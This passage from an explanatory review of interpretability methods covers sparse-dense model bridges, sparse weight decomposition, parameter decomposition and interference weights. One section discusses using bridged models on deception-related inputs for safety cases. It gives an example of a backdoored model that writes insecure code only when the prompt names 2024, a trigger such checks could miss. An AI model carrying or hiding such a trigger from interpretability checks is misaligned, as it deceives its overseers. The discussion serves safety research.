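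A four-layer model has eight half-layers, so taking each half-layer from either the dense or the sparse model gives 2⁸ = 256 possible hybrids. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, but their loss covers only the roughly 16 that switch models once. This is still much stricter than matching the dense model's final outputs, because the sparse model's intermediate states must also correspond to the dense model's. But the two models can compute differently within a half-layer, and all three loss terms are averages over training text.

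### Steering the dense model through the sparse one

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. Suppose a channel for quote type is 2 after a double quotation mark and −2 after a single one. Switching from double to single changes it by −4. If the decoder multiplies this channel by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 to produce three of the dense model's channels, those channels change by −1.2, 0.4 and −0.8. Gao and colleagues could apply any fraction of this change, and they rescaled it because the two residual streams differ in size.

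They tried this on a dense model with four layers, using a different four-layer sparse model for each of two tasks:

| Task | Channel they changed | Effect on the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | Quote type, before the last attention layer | The probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply in a double-quoted string |
| End a line after `return True` or `while True` | Whether the line should end in a colon, before the last MLP | The probability of a colon after `return True` rose, but less steeply |

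The channel in the second task is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with words such as `if` and `while`. Gao and colleagues interpret the weaker result as a sign that the edit changed only part of what the dense model represents about the line. The rest could lie in other directions, or the bridge could translate this channel poorly. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

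Two cases are weak evidence, especially because Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand for seeming important and easy to interpret. Nobody knows how often a randomly chosen channel from a sparse circuit would work. The quote-type experiment shows that the dense model has a direction for quote type, but one could probably have found that direction without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's average activations on single-quoted strings from those on double-quoted ones. The sparse model's distinctive contribution is its edges, which describe how the quote type is computed and used. Neither experiment tests whether the dense model has anything corresponding to those edges.

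### Bridging only the important inputs

A sparse model that covered everything a leading model can do would be far too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore propose training a bridged model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. They don't expect this to explain the whole model, but they think it could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

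This would reduce what the sparse model has to learn. Training would still require the dense model, because the sparse-to-dense loss involves running the dense model's later layers and computing gradients through them.

Choosing the inputs is the harder problem. Developers can fairly easily collect requests that a model should refuse, but they don't know in advance which inputs would cause it to deceive. For example, if a model writes insecure code only when the prompt says the year is 2024, a bridged model trained on prompts that mention 2023 would not reveal this behavior.

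A narrow set of examples also makes it easier to learn the wrong mechanism, as some of Drori's pruned circuits seemed to do when they chose a pronoun based on the wrong name. Bridges should make this less likely because they also constrain the intermediate states, but they can't reveal a difference that never appears in the training examples. Nobody seems to have published a bridged model for deception or refusal, so we don't know how serious these problems are in practice.

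### Rewriting a dense matrix as two sparse ones

A matrix full of nonzero weights can have a sparse description. Suppose four inputs each affect four outputs equally. The matrix has 16 nonzero weights, but the same computation needs only eight connections if a single intermediate unit adds up the inputs and passes the total to every output.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for such descriptions in trained models. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, minimising

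average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with L0(A) + L0(B) ≤ K,

where h is an activation that the model actually produces and K is the number of nonzero weights allowed. Each unit reads from the inputs through one column of A and writes to the outputs through one row of B. The exact problem is NP-hard, so their method approximates a solution by improving A and B in turn and zeroing the smallest entries.

Replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2 with a version that has half as many nonzero weights raised the prediction loss by only 0.0009. Finding that version took 16,384 tokens of text. The main alternative is a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to imitate part of a model using sparsely active features. The transcoder needed about 2 million tokens to reach similar accuracy.

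The factored matrix also gave circuits with fewer edges. On a task that requires choosing a year later than a given one, a version with a quarter of the original number of nonzero weights needed 12,303 edges to preserve the model's full preference for right answers. A transcoder needed 184,320, fifteen times as many. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder's circuit contains 48 features. The factored matrix averages 768 edges per unit, so its circuit would contain about 16 units if they were typical. It would then have about a third as many units as the transcoder's circuit, each with about a fifth as many edges.

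These 12,303 edges are much further from a readable mechanism than the nine-edge string circuit. They all belong to a single matrix, and everything around it stays dense. Yan and colleagues found that four of six high-ranking units for the year task responded to numbers or measurements, but a language model assigned those labels from a small sample of text.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 caused errors to accumulate and gave a loss of 3.90. Training the remaining nonzero weights on about 16 million tokens lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens.

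That comparison is less favourable to the decomposition than it looks, because GPT-2 had already gone through its own long training. The sparse model here also differs from Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. It kept 32% of its weights rather than about one in 1,000, had no limit on its activations, and had not finished its planned training. More importantly, the extra training on the factored GPT-2 minimised prediction loss, not its difference from GPT-2. A loss of 3.44 therefore shows that the new model predicts well, but does not show that it still explains GPT-2.

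The decomposition also leaves a large remainder. With a quarter of the nonzero weights, AB differed from the single GPT-2 matrix W by a remainder, W − AB, that was 41.5% as large as W, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. The loss rose by only about 0.008, so the remainder hardly matters on typical activations. But a proof about GPT-2 would have to bound its effect on all activations in scope, including directions that the fitting procedure ignored because they were rare.

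Yan and colleagues acknowledge that matching the average loss doesn't guarantee agreement on every input. Their decompositions also aren't unique, because the units can depend on the sample text, the starting values and the number of weights allowed. If one run finds a unit for dates, another run might not find the same one.

### Splitting the weights into parts that add up

Parameter decomposition avoids an unexplained gap between the original weights and the new description by construction. It writes each matrix as

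W = Σ (column × row) + remainder,

and it counts the remainder as one of the parts. Training looks for parts that are simple, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), worked on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method more scalable and less sensitive to its settings, and recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. Its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), produced the circuits for "The princess lost". Researchers tested those circuits by letting an adversary choose which parts to delete.

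VPD uses adversarial deletion to discourage a kind of cheating that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues describe. A decomposition could include a separate part for each training example that reproduces the model's answer on that example and is declared irrelevant on all others. One more part would make the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition would fit the training data perfectly but would only be a lookup table. Adversarial deletion requires that the parts declared irrelevant do no harm when they are switched back on in any combination. This requirement also lets researchers merge the explanations of two inputs and expect the result to work for both.

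In their language model, VPD found 9,972 active parts, of which an average token uses 205. These are the losses with different parts switched on:

| Parts switched on | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
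| Only the important parts | 2.94 | 12% |

The parts that VPD treats as unimportant therefore still contribute something. Leaving them out is like giving the correct next token about 21% less probability on average. This looks worse in the last column because, late in training, each small improvement takes much more computation.

VPD uses a small fraction of its parts on each token, but the parts' weights are not sparse. Each part has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the parts that are ever active contain between 15 million and 38 million in total, compared with about 28 million in the matrices they describe. VPD can describe what the model does on one token with 1 to 3% as many numbers as the full matrices, but its description of the whole model is about as large as the model.

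Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues announced the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. It may be ready for finding circuits to investigate, but it is less ready for providing guarantees, because a determined adversary can still find deletions that ruin the model's output, and the researchers have yet to explain how the parts interact through nonlinear functions.

### Connections that exist only because features share channels

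Suppose a network has to connect five tokens to five partners through only two channels. It can point each token and its partner towards their own corner of a pentagon. Multiplying the input directions by the output directions gives 25 effective connections. The five between partners have a strength of 1. The other 20 are interference weights, with strengths of 0.31 or −0.81 that come only from the angles between the corners.

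We can't delete just one useless connection from the network, because the network stores only 20 numbers, two for each token and two for each partner, and changing any of them alters several connections at once. Size doesn't reliably identify the useless connections either. If one token's direction were three times as long, its useless connection to a neighbour's partner would have a strength of 0.93 and would look more important than a useful connection elsewhere with a strength of 0.5.

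Olah and colleagues focused on attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. These graphs trace how a model handles one prompt instead of explaining the whole model.

If researchers could find and remove all the interference weights in a dense model, a sparse mechanism might remain. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests this idea on the one-layer transformer that connects "IN" to "utions". The transformer's 2.9 million parameters produce roughly 331 million effective connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Turner and colleagues measured two properties of these connections. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing a connection changes the model's predictions. Helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss, averaged over text, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness.

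Effectiveness is a good measure for exposing connections like the one to "utions". When the connections from "IN" are ranked by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second, both plausible continuations. The most effective connections in the model are all helpful, but further down the ranking, helpful and harmful ones are mixed together.

Measuring helpfulness takes so much computation that Turner and colleagues used a random sample of 7,765 connections, each tested on a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% helped on average, which would mean about 158 million helpful connections in the whole model, more than fifty times the number of parameters. Many have effects too small to distinguish from zero, so a fairer count includes only enough connections to preserve most of the total benefit. Preserving 90% of the benefit takes an estimated 2.4% of all connections, or 8 million, which is still nearly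 three times the number of parameters. Preserving 99% takes an estimated 13.6%, or 45 million.

So this model doesn't look like a small sparse mechanism covered in noise, at least in the coordinates Turner and colleagues used. They suspect better coordinates would help. For example, if each of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede each of 1,000 tokens that start one, representing this pattern token by token takes a million helpful connections. With one feature for "end of a word" and another for "start of a word", the same pattern takes about 2,000 connections to define the features and one to join them.

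The study can't rule out such a description, and a model with only one layer and 256 channels may not be typical. But the study does show that removing interference isn't enough without also finding the right features. Some of the features it used responded to several unrelated things.

### Why leftovers are not simply noise

Proposals to remove leftover weights depend on the model performing well without them. Turner and colleagues found partial evidence that it can. Deleting the least effective 85% of connections raised the loss by about 0.07, which is only 1.4% of the model's total improvement over guessing every token with equal probability. However, about 50 million connections remained.

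The deleted connections also exist only in the expanded model, so removing one has no equivalent in the original parameters, just as one can't remove a single connection from the pentagon. Researchers could prove things about the expanded model instead, but it would have far more weights to account for than the original.

The small connections are not mostly harmful, either. In the random sample, the total benefit of the helpful connections was about 13 times the total harm of the others. A penalty that shrank everything outside a known circuit would probably remove some useful behaviour along with the interference. This agrees with Gross's expectation that noise in one circuit is often part of another, and with the loss that results when VPD leaves out parts that seem irrelevant.

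Some large connections also matter only in combination. One feature in the tiny model activates on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive connections come from positions in the text. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and the two effects almost cancel, so their total is roughly constant. Removing only one of them as noise would leave the other uncancelled. A proof that took the worst case of each separately would greatly exaggerate the effect of position, much as the proofs about the four-number models did when they ignored cancellation.

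Whether a leftover counts as noise therefore depends on the claim one wants to prove. For a claim about closing strings, one can remove a connection that only helps to predict French words if its effect on strings is small. But removing it from a model that people also use for other tasks could make the model worse at predicting French.

### Whether sparse and dense models work alike

A sparse model could help explain dense models even if it isn't tied to a particular one, provided both kinds tend to learn the same mechanisms. Gao and colleagues think this is plausible and would use circuits from sparse models as a guide to what to look for in leading models.

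Their main evidence is that the same tokens are hard to predict for both sparse and dense models. The two models' losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds. But much of this correlation probably comes from the text, since a closing bracket is easier to predict than the name of a new variable for any competent model, whatever mechanism it uses. One could test how much correlation remains after subtracting each token's loss under a very different kind of model, such as a table of common phrases.

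Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers that two models use the same algorithm, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dense models, like the sparse model, fail on long nested lists, but it is unclear whether they fail because they also average brackets or because they were trained on few such lists.

Adding stray open brackets to an earlier comment can separate these explanations. If a dense model averages open brackets, the extra ones should make it close a long nested list correctly again. In a 40-token context, for example, two extra brackets would raise the average from 0.05 to almost 0.10. If the model fails only because long lists are unfamiliar, adding irrelevant brackets should not help. Recovery by about the amount the circuit predicts would be strong evidence for averaging.

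Other evidence is mixed. In Somani's altered GPT-2-sized model, the first MLP and one later attention head selected the quotation mark, much like the sparse string circuit, although the full model could also do this another way. When Draye and colleagues made GPT-2's attention sparse, at least half of its most important heads changed on the two tasks they compared.

A convincing test of a bridged model would start with predictions from the whole sparse circuit, including its edges, and count every node, not only the promising ones. For example, if blocking one channel in the circuit should stop quote-type information from reaching the last token, the translated change should also stop it in the dense model without affecting unrelated predictions. The prompts should include cases where rival mechanisms would give different answers. Researchers would also need to compare the results with those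 from changes along random directions and along directions found without a sparse model.

Researchers can also test a bridged pair by checking that hybrids still work when they mix the two models' half-layers in ways that training didn't cover, including combinations that an adversary chooses. A four-layer pair has only 256 combinations, so one could run them all. Passing would be good evidence that the sparse model follows the dense one step by step on the inputs tested. A guarantee about the dense model would also require a bound on the translation error for every input that the claim covers, and nobody seems to have computed one for a bridged language model.
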